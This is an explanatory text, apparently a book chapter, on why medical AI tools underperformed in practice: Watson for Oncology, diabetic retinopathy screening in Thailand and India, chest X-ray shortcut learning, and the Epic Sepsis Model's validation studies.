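4. For each remaining candidate, it searched again for supporting passages, and more than 50 scoring programs rated them. One passage was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Programs that compared words rated the two names about equally, but one that compared grammar preferred Nixon, because he received the pardon.
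5. A model trained on questions with known answers combined the scores into a level of confidence, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if that was high enough.

By 2010, when the system answered only the 70% of clues it was most confident about, it got about 85% of them right. Past winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right, although they could answer only when they beat their rivals to the buzzer.

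IBM also checked whether the method worked on other questions. In 2008 the system got more than half of *Jeopardy!* clues right, but only about 35% of the questions from TREC, a research contest. The team then added components built for TREC and retrained the final scoring on TREC questions, which raised its TREC accuracy above 60%.

That recovery depended on TREC questions with known answers. Cancer treatment has no comparable set of questions. Several treatments may be reasonable for one patient, the result may take years to appear, and nobody finds out how the same patient would have done on a different drug.

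### Invented patients

In 2012 IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, to train Watson to recommend treatments. The product went on sale in 2015. A user enters a patient's details, and the program sorts treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

Watson for Oncology's task probably had little in common with answering quiz clues. In *Journal Review*, a critique of one study of the product, Coiera (2018) infers from the study's appendix that the program received a coded list of features for each patient and may have been a statistical classifier. Two oncology fellows in that study read the patients' records and picked out the features, so people did the reading, which was the hard part of the quiz system's job.

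The training cases were "synthetic", meaning the New York doctors had made them up. According to IBM slides from July 2017, quoted in STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), one or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer, using between 106 cases (ovarian) and 635 (lung). The program therefore learned those doctors' preferences and had no information about which treatments had worked.

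Memorial Sloan Kettering said that developers had started with real past cases in 2014, but that they used invented cases because old ones do not reflect the newest standards of care and invented ones can cover a wider range of treatments. The argument is reasonable, since a program trained on ten-year-old decisions would recommend ten-year-old treatments. But someone would have to check that the invented patients resembled real ones, as Jonathan Chen of Stanford told STAT. Meanwhile, a senior IBM executive said publicly that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data".

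### The MD Anderson project

MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, paid for a different Watson system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which was meant to help doctors elsewhere provide the same standard of care as MD Anderson's specialists. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) puts the total cost at $62.1 million. According to the trade magazine CIO, almost $40 million went to IBM and more than $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without board approval.

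The hospital signed the first contract in June 2012 and extended it 12 times. The project began with one group of blood disorders, added five types of leukaemia after eight months, and later added lung cancer. In 2016 the hospital replaced its electronic records system, and nobody updated the Watson software to read the new records. IBM ended its support that September. No doctor had used the system in patient care, and IBM and the university agreed that it was not ready for clinical use.

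The university's audit, published in January 2017, examined only contracts and purchasing. The auditors wrote that it was not an opinion on whether Watson worked, though it is often taken as one. IBM told the *Wall Street Journal* that the initial pilot had succeeded. The university's chancellor admitted that goals had shifted and that the records were too incomplete to determine whether the contractors had met them. The system never reached patients, so the $62 million spent on it produced no evidence about the quality of its advice.

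### Agreement with the tumour board

Most large cancer hospitals have a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to decide on treatment. A concordance study measures how often the board and the software choose the same treatment for the same patients.

Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, reported that Watson agreed with the tumor board at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, on 93% of 638 breast cancers. They counted a case as agreement if Watson listed the board's choice as either "recommended" or "for consideration". The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, and Watson assessed the cases in 2016, when newer treatments were available. To allow for this, the board reviewed every case of disagreement again without knowing Watson's advice.

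Coiera objects that the board did not also reconsider the cases where it had agreed with Watson. Reviewing only the disagreements could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. In the first comparison, the board agreed with Watson for 73% of patients, or about 466. It then reconsidered the other 172 and switched to one of Watson's options in about 128 of them. It would presumably have changed its mind about some of the 466 as well. If it had moved away from Watson's options in one in ten of those, the final agreement rate would have been about 86%.

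He also objects to the definition of agreement. In the first comparison, the board's choice matched a "recommended" treatment in only 46% of cases. The rest of the agreement came from treatments listed as "for consideration", and the study does not report how long that list was. A program that listed every known treatment there would always agree with any board.

Press coverage of an earlier version of the study shows how much the agreement rate depended on how agreement was counted. HMP Global Learning Network reported 90% agreement overall, but 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. Every patient is in one of those two groups, so the overall rate would have to lie between 45% and 80% if agreement were counted the same way. The 90% must therefore come from a looser definition of agreement.

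Results from other hospitals varied widely. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea. The table shows agreement for four cancers, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Cancer | Patients | "Recommended" or "for consideration" | "Recommended" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectal | 148 | 90% | 82% |
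| Breast | 890 | 89% | 61% |
| Lung | 374 | 80% | 36% |
| Stomach | 107 | 58% | 30% |

The breast figures include the Bengaluru patients, counted after the second review. The stomach figures come from only two studies. One of them, *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), covered 65 patients at a Korean hospital. In the seven studies that reported every category, doctors chose a treatment Watson marked as not recommended in 10% of cases, and in another 6% they chose one it did not list.

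### Why agreement does not show benefit

Zhou and colleagues found that many disagreements between Watson and doctors had local causes, so low agreement does not prove that Watson's advice was bad. Researchers in one Chinese study found 65.8% agreement on lung cancer and estimated that adding two drugs widely used in China to Watson's options would have raised it to 93.2%. Some Korean patients did not get a drug that both Watson and the doctors recommended, because national insurance did not cover it. In other cases, Watson lacked knowledge that the doctors had. One patient had both lung cancer and active tuberculosis, and the doctors treated the tuberculosis first because the standard cancer treatment could have made it spread rapidly.

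High agreement doesn't prove that the advice is good either. When Watson and the board agree, the patient gets the treatment the board would have chosen anyway, so the software can improve a specialist's decision only when the two disagree. A concordance study doesn't show who was right in those cases. A Dutch company that was helping IBM introduce the product told STAT that it did not care about concordance and wanted to know "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking".

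The best argument for concordance is that it could matter most in hospitals without specialists. Somashekhar and colleagues suggest that the software could be most helpful there, since a doctor working alone might get roughly the advice a good tumour board would give. This could be true, but their study did not test it, because the Bengaluru hospital had a tumour board and oncology fellows prepared the data. The study also left out several rarer breast cancers that Watson had not been trained on, which a small hospital would still have to treat. One of the Chinese studies found that getting Watson's report took about 7 minutes, compared with 16 for a team discussion, but this would save time only if doctors skipped the discussion.

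A more informative design compares doctors' decisions with and without the software. The review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists a study of OncoDoc2, a breast cancer system based on treatment guidelines. Decisions at staff meetings matched the system's advice 72.9% of the time without it and 93.4% with it. This suggests that doctors changed their minds, which is stronger evidence of benefit, but it doesn't show whether patients did better.

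### The internal slides

In July 2018 STAT reported on two internal presentations that Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had given in June and July 2017. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy plus bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding. According to the slides, nobody had consulted a statistician about the number of training cases, and the New York doctors' preferences sometimes departed from national guidelines. A doctor at a Florida hospital had told IBM that his hospital bought the product "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases.

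Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the bevacizumab recommendation came from system testing and that no real patient had received it. Its reply covered only that case, not the complaints from hospitals already using the product. The documents did not mention any harm to patients. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, quotes IBM as saying that the account was not "accurate or timely" and that it had released 11 updates in the past year, including national guidelines for several cancers. The updates may well have fixed some of the faults, but IBM gave no test results to show it.

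The claim that 230 hospitals used Watson for Oncology comes from the same statement. IBM said that 230 hospitals used its "oncology and genomics offerings", so the number using Watson for Oncology was probably lower. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

### A missing test

The *Jeopardy!* result was sound, because IBM had tested the quiz system on thousands of clues it had not trained on, and nothing that happened in hospitals contradicts it. But anyone who treated that result as a forecast of how well Watson for Oncology would choose cancer drugs was relying on the brand, since the oncology system was a different program, trained in a different way.

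Concordance is more like the other failures in this history. Like Netflix's rating error, it was a proxy, but Netflix could run live tests and drop whatever did not help. IBM was selling the product from 2015, while the nine studies that Zhou and colleagues combined came out between 2017 and 2019. Norden, a co-author of the Bengaluru paper, said in his slides that the concordance studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He also warned that, now that hospitals were paying for the product, a rigorous study would be "a very high-risk endeavor that could be embarrassing at best".

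Watson for Oncology is mainly a case of a product sold without a relevant test, and only secondarily of a misleading benchmark. Image-reading systems from the same years at least had strong published accuracy against a known diagnosis. A reasonable first test of Watson would have been to show outside specialists the cases where it and a tumour board disagreed, and ask which advice was better without revealing whose it was. A trial could then have compared patients whose doctors used Watson with patients whose doctors did not. Norden expected the system "as currently designed" to make little difference to costs, quality of care or how closely doctors followed guidelines.

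## Why did image-reading systems with specialist-level accuracy struggle in clinics?

Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease stayed accurate in Thai clinics, but it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took, and patients whose photographs were rejected had to travel to a specialist. Some programs that read chest X-rays had a different problem. They were less accurate than they seemed, because they had partly learned to recognise the hospital an image came from.

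### Photographs good enough to grade

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, and it can cause blindness if untreated. Specialists grade photographs of the back of the eye as showing no, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative disease (the most advanced stage). Screening programmes usually refer patients with moderate or worse disease.

In 2016 researchers at Google trained a neural network on more than 130,000 retinal photographs from the United States and India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) list its results in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. On 9,963 American test photographs, the stricter threshold gave 90.3% sensitivity and 98.1% specificity for disease that needed referral, and the looser one gave 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity. The figures for 1,748 photographs from France were within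 about three percentage points. The program therefore lost much less accuracy on photographs from a new source than image classifiers did on new everyday photographs.

The photographs were a weaker guide to how the system would perform in clinics. *Replication study* (2018), which tried to reproduce the original study, reports that ophthalmologists had rated every image in the original for quality as well as disease. Only an estimated 75% of the images in a public collection from the same American source were good enough to grade. Others were out of focus, too dark or too bright.

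Google then tested a newer version in Thailand, which had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. The national screening programme aimed to screen at least 60% of them each year but reached fewer than half. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, compared the software with the programme's 13 graders, one from each health region, who included ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians. On 25,326 photographs, the software had a sensitivity of 97%, compared with 74% for the graders, and a specificity of 96%, compared with 98% for the graders.

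The study treated a grade as correct whenever the program and the human grader agreed on it, and sent mainly the disagreements to retinal specialists. This made both the program's and the graders' figures look better. The Bengaluru study of Watson had a similar flaw. To check the effect, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had specialists review 5% of the agreed cases too. Extrapolating from that sample lowered the program's sensitivity to 86% and the graders' to 61%, so the program was still more sensitive.

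Second, the team left out 4,595 photographs, about 15% of the total, because the program, the grader or both had judged them ungradable. It also left out patients with certain other eye diseases. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions may have inflated the program's accuracy.

### Eleven clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses used the program. The researchers visited 11 Thai clinics over eight months to watch eye screenings and interview the nurses. Before they had the program, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to an ophthalmologist in batches, typically getting results one to two weeks later. The program could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

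Google's program often gave no grade because Google had designed it to refuse photographs below a certain quality, to avoid wrong grades. It rejected more than a fifth of the photographs it received, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng about the clinic study, mentions clinics that took the pictures with the ceiling lights on.

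Under the study's original rules, patients whose photographs the program rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who could not easily take time off work or did not own a car. Nurses were frustrated when the program rejected a picture they thought showed a healthy eye, and some lost time retaking or editing photographs. One nurse could not get a clean picture of a whole retina, so she took two partial ones and wanted the program to combine them. Some patients were put off the screening because they might have to go to hospital immediately.

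The program also ran on remote servers, so the clinic had to upload every photograph over its internet connection. At one clinic, patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and the nurse could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

Nurses still saw uses for the system. Most could tell that a retina looked abnormal but not how severe the damage was, and they hoped to learn from the system's grades. Several also wanted to use its results as evidence with doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. When the system worked, it helped one nurse work faster after she had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

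During the study, the researchers changed the referral rule so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected photograph together with the patient's medical records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This prevented unnecessary journeys but gave specialists back some of the work that the program was supposed to take off them.

### How the accuracy and the complaints can both be right

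The fieldwork ran alongside a study of the program's accuracy, probably *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022). In that study, nine Thai primary care sites used the program on 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional retina specialists also read every photograph as a safety check, and a separate panel of specialists decided the correct answer.

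In detecting sight-threatening disease, the program was right 94.7% of the time and the regional specialists 93.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The program had higher sensitivity, 91.4% compared with 84.8%, and almost the same specificity. Its accuracy in earlier tests had largely carried over.

These figures do not measure how long photographs took to upload or how many patients had to travel because the program could not grade their images. The sites referred 31.5% of patients, but their reasons included ungradable photographs and poor eyesight as well as retinal disease.

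A German study shows how much a program's measured accuracy depends on how rejected photographs are counted. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025), Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues tested IDx-DR, a rival program that US regulators had cleared in 2018, on 1,716 patients at a diabetes hospital. Staff took the photographs without using drops to widen the pupils. The program rejected the photographs of 25.5% of patients, and another 7.8% lacked a complete set. The table shows how well the program detected disease worse than mild under three ways of counting these patients. The last row is calculated from the paper's counts.

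| Patients without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% | 83% |
| Counted as errors | 53% | 57% |
| Counted as referred to a doctor | 94% | 57% |

The first row shows the kind of figure that accuracy studies usually report. The second assumes that patients without a result went home unexamined, and the third assumes that the clinic sent them all to an ophthalmologist. In the third case, the clinic would miss only 2 of the 134 patients with severe disease, but it would refer 900 patients, about 600 of whom had mild disease or none. This may be acceptable in a hospital with ophthalmologists on site, but in Thailand most patients with diabetes live at least 100 kilometres from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work.

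Patients without a result were also more likely to have disease worse than mild (about 23%, compared with 16% of those the program graded). Leaving them out of a study therefore excludes some of the people screening most needs to find.

In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), a commentary on the Thai accuracy study, the ophthalmologists Yuan and Lee called benefits such as better attendance at follow-up appointments and less work for human graders "implied but unproven". They added that finding more disease would help only if the local health system could treat it.

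### Rejection rates in recent use

Google's program has since screened more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, checked one photograph from each of 4,537 patients screened between 2019 and 2023. On the gradable photographs, the program had 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for advanced (severe or proliferative) disease. It graded the few advanced cases it missed as moderate, so those patients still got a referral. Only about half of the photographs it flagged as advanced showed advanced disease, because just 3.7% of all the gradable photographs did.

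The program classified 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists who checked them. It rejected about a third of photographs from people over 60 and 15% of those from younger people, possibly because older people are more likely to have cloudy lenses and pupils that do not open fully.

In this sample, unusable photographs appear to have led to more referrals than disease did. The program rejected 947 photographs and found disease that called for a referral in at most 906. Clinics could take up to three photographs of each eye and use drops if all of them failed, so some rejected photographs may not have led to a referral. Brant and colleagues note that clinics could adjust the quality threshold, which Google had set high to protect the accuracy of the grades. A lower threshold would spare some patients a trip, but the program would have to grade worse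 pictures.

A different program, tested at a community health centre in Moga, India, rejected too few images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that the program accepted 99.5% of 686 eyes, while human graders found 50 of them ungradable, 21 because of cataracts. The program's sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 78.9%. A low rejection rate can therefore mean that a program is grading images that specialists cannot read.

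Some recent studies still leave out poor-quality photographs. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, calculated accuracy only from photographs that human graders had rated excellent.

Accuracy also varies between products. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician, a professional magazine, describes a test of eight commercial programs on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. The programs found between 83.7% and 98.7% of disease that needed referral, and wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of visits in which the patient had no visible retinopathy. If England used the software for the 2.2 million people it screens each year, the best program would spare human graders about 1.7 million visits and the worst about 570,000. Scotland has used automated triage since 2011 and Singapore uses a similar system nationally, but most established national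 programmes have not adopted such software widely.

The best evidence that immediate results can change care comes from a randomised trial described in the same review. Among young people with diabetes, everyone offered AI screening at their clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. The trial measured attendance, not eyesight, but poor attendance was a large part of Thailand's problem. In 2024 Google said it was licensing its program to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years.

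### Recognising the hospital

The retinopathy program could grade photographs from countries not represented in its training data. Programs for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had more trouble with new hospitals. One reason, Zech and colleagues (2018) found in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, was that neural networks could tell which hospital system, and even which department, an X-ray came from. Scanners, settings and the markers that staff place on the image all differ between sites. Torralba and Efros had similarly found in 2011 that a classifier could guess which collection an everyday photograph came from.

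This matters when some hospitals have more pneumonia than others. Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, of which 10 have it. A program that recognises only the hospital gives every X-ray from A a high score and every one from B a low score. About 97% of the pneumonia cases come from A, and 59% of the X-rays without pneumonia come from B. A case outranks a non-case when the case comes from A and the non-case from B, and ties count as half, so

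AUC = 0.97 × 0.59 + ½ × (0.97 × 0.41 + 0.03 × 0.59) ≈ 0.78

Inside either hospital, the same program would do no better than guessing.

Zech and colleagues combined test X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York and the US National Institutes of Health, where pneumonia rates were very different. A model that ignored the images and used only each system's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861, so a network with a similar score on the combined data might not have learned to recognize pneumonia.

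The researchers then built training sets in which the gap between the hospitals' pneumonia rates was larger or smaller. The larger the gap, the more the networks used the hospital to make predictions, and the worse they did on X-rays from elsewhere. This is stronger evidence that the networks relied on the hospital than a drop in accuracy at a new hospital, which could also happen because the patients there are different or the doctors label images differently.

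Even a network trained and tested at a single hospital can rely on clues other than signs of disease. If intensive care uses one scanner and outpatient clinics another, the network can learn that images from the first scanner usually show sicker people. The direction of the X-ray beam can give the same clue, because staff often X-ray bedridden patients from the front, while patients who can stand usually have the beam pass from back to front. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a pneumonia classifier so that its output carried no information about the beam's direction. This classifier did better than an ordinary one on X-rays from another hospital.

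### COVID-19

In 2020 many research groups built programs to detect COVID-19 in chest images. Because they needed data quickly, they often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one public collection and X-rays of other people from an older one. A program could then separate the two groups by recognising which collection an image came from, an even easier shortcut than the one Zech and colleagues had found.

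DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers mapped which parts of each image most affected the prediction. These often included the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and the edges of the picture, where there is no lung. They also used a second network to alter X-rays until the detector changed its answer, which revealed the features it associated with the disease. Such maps can be hard to interpret, since a patch of lung may be highlighted for the wrong reason. The test on other hospitals' images is clearer evidence that the networks would have failed in use.

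The wider literature had similar weaknesses. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts and colleagues (2021) searched for papers from January to early October 2020 that described new models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers and kept 415 after a first screening. A quality check left 61, and none of the models in those papers was of potential clinical use.

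Many papers used too few patients, did not test their model on data from other hospitals, or described their methods too vaguely for anyone to repeat the work. Some researchers used public datasets built from earlier datasets, so the same image could end up in both the training and the test data. Another common mistake was to use X-rays of young children as examples of pneumonia without COVID-19. Almost all the COVID-19 patients were adults, so a program could score well by telling adults from children.

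## Why did a widely used sepsis alarm perform worse than its developer reported?

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Its developer, Epic Systems, reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in the best-known independent test the AUC was 0.63. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and counted each case as starting when a clinician acted. The model therefore partly learned to recognise patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, much as some chest X-ray programs had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. It also performed worst in hospitals with the sickest patients.

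Epic released a second version in 2022. It ranks patients much better, but most of its alarms are still false.

### How the alarm works

The model is part of Epic's electronic records software, which more than half of US hospitals use. The first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It weights each item in a patient's record, adds up the weighted items and converts the total into a probability. Epic built it from about 405,000 patient encounters.

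Every 15 minutes, the model turns a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other records into a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert (MedCity News, 2021). In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model, describes the score as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's threshold of 6 therefore flags anyone whose estimated chance is at least 6%. Even if the scores were exactly right, most alerts near that threshold would be false.

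### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged patients in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity and positive predictive value follow from these figures:

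true alarms = 2,552 − 1,709 = 843

sensitivity = 843 / 2,552 = 33%

positive predictive value = 843 / 6,971 = 12%

The other 6,128 alarms were false. Even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Doctors had given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught, without needing its alerts. Only the other 183, or one in 38 of all the patients it flagged, could have been treated earlier because of an alert.

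### Epic's objections

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply, which disputed the study. Epic said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. It said the threshold was low, which suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

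A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms without changing the AUC, but the model would have missed more than the two thirds of cases it already missed. The 183 patients count in the model's favour, although the study could not show how many of them would have been treated earlier because of an alert.

The dispute over how to define sepsis is harder to settle. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says departments and hospitals bill differently, so billing codes are an unreliable record of who had sepsis. Epic had also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained this way learns to predict which cases doctors will notice and when. The Michigan team instead used official surveillance criteria, and accepted diagnosis codes only if the patient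 also had signs of inflammation and organ damage.

Singh's criticism was that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients, not that Epic had miscalculated. Some evidence suggests that the definition accounts for much of the gap. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cull and other researchers found an AUC of 0.83 at another hospital when they identified sepsis by diagnosis codes. That is the top of Epic's range, though the patients were different too.

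### Alerts that come after the doctor has acted

Suppose a patient's score is 3 at 8 a.m. and 4 at 10 a.m. At 11 a.m. a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. The first version of the model uses antibiotics as an input, so the score rises to 9 at 11.15. At 1 p.m. the patient meets the official criteria for sepsis. The model gave almost two hours' warning if researchers count every score up to 1 p.m., but it missed the case if they stop counting at 11 a.m.

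Kamran and other Michigan researchers tested the alarm on 77,582 hospital stays. Dutta and colleagues report that its AUC in this study fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when only scores from before treatment counted. Excluding the later scores makes the test harder, but it is the right test of an early warning, because an alert adds little once the doctor has begun treatment.

Results were similar at two county hospitals in Houston where the alarm was live. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that it went off in 7,183 of 145,885 emergency department visits in 2023, at Epic's recommended threshold of 6. Of the patients it flagged, 2,253 had sepsis at some point in their stay, a positive predictive value of 31%. Counting only the 550 who developed sepsis within six hours after the alert, the window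 Epic recommends, lowers that value to 7.6%. The median warning time was 0 minutes, and in half of the 2,253 cases the alert came after sepsis had begun, so the 31% includes more than a thousand alerts that came too late to give any warning.

### Sicker patients, worse predictions

The model's performance also depended on the hospital. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

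Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) list the nine AUCs, from 0.54 to 0.72, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at both hospitals where fewer than 5% had it.

A higher rate of sepsis would not by itself lower the AUC, so the patients without sepsis probably differed too. A cancer patient with a fever and abnormal blood counts looks much more like a sepsis case than someone recovering from a knee operation does.

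Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan and got an average AUC of 0.65, well below the range Epic reported. The average is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital, because chance explains very little of the variation between sites. It also leaves out Cull's AUC of 0.83.

Epic's other prediction tools had mixed results. Its deterioration index, which predicts death or unplanned transfer to intensive care, averaged 0.79 in independent tests, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. An index that predicts which patients are near the end of life averaged 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89. Death is easy to date and define, so disputes over definitions cannot explain every shortfall. But two of the three studies of that index covered only cancer patients, and the third, on people aged 65 or older, found 0.82.

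Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson says hospitals can now adjust the sepsis model to their own patients and points to a test of the new version in four health systems.

### The second version

The new version uses a long series of small decision trees, the method that Koren's team used to blend its Netflix models. Epic also stopped training on billing codes and instead used Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. A hospital can retrain the model on its own past patients.

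In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters, after each health system had retrained it. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last column counts every score above that threshold as an alert.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | Positive predictive value | Alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours |
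|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The team also ran the old version silently on the same patients. Its AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value was 7% to 14%. The new version did better at every site. Testing both versions on the same patients gives stronger evidence of progress than comparing the new version's AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 with the old version's 0.63 from 2021, because the 2026 test also included emergency patients who went home the same day. At some sites, the old version did better on this mix of patients than it had in Michigan's earlier test.

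The new version also depends much less on what doctors have already done. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often ordered when doctors suspect sepsis), the AUC fell by only about 0.02 at each site. Among the cases it caught, the median warning ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors.

MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital could not just copy another's threshold.

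Epic advises against using the scores in the first hour of a patient's stay unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The model gave no usable warning for them, and the AUCs do not cover them.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues show how much the definition of sepsis matters by scoring the same predictions against three definitions. They ran the alarm's second version silently on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. The predictive values and warning times in the table are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

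| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, used in research and to train the model | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1, used by Medicare to judge hospitals | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event, used by the CDC for surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

SEP-1 gives the highest AUC, but its positive predictive value is lower than that of Sepsis-3 because it counts fewer than half as many cases. The CDC's definition gives the shortest warning, probably because it dates sepsis earliest, at a median of 1.7 hours after arrival. A developer could truthfully report an AUC of 0.85 or 0.94 for the same program at the same hospitals, depending on the definition used.

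The choice of patients matters even more. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. These patients are easy to rank below the septic ones. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

All three definitions fail to count an alarm's most valuable successes. Sepsis-3, for example, counts a patient only if clinicians ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert for a patient whose sepsis nobody ever recognised would count as false.

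### Scoring each patient or each prediction

A patient who stays five days gets almost 500 scores, and researchers must decide how to turn them into one result. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tried two methods on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They used the second version of Epic's model without local retraining and set the threshold at 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point.

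The usual method gives each patient one score. For patients who developed sepsis, this was their highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was their highest score during the whole stay. Measured this way, the AUC was 0.86, and there were about six false alerts for each true one.

In the other method, Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the predictions every hour, taking the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

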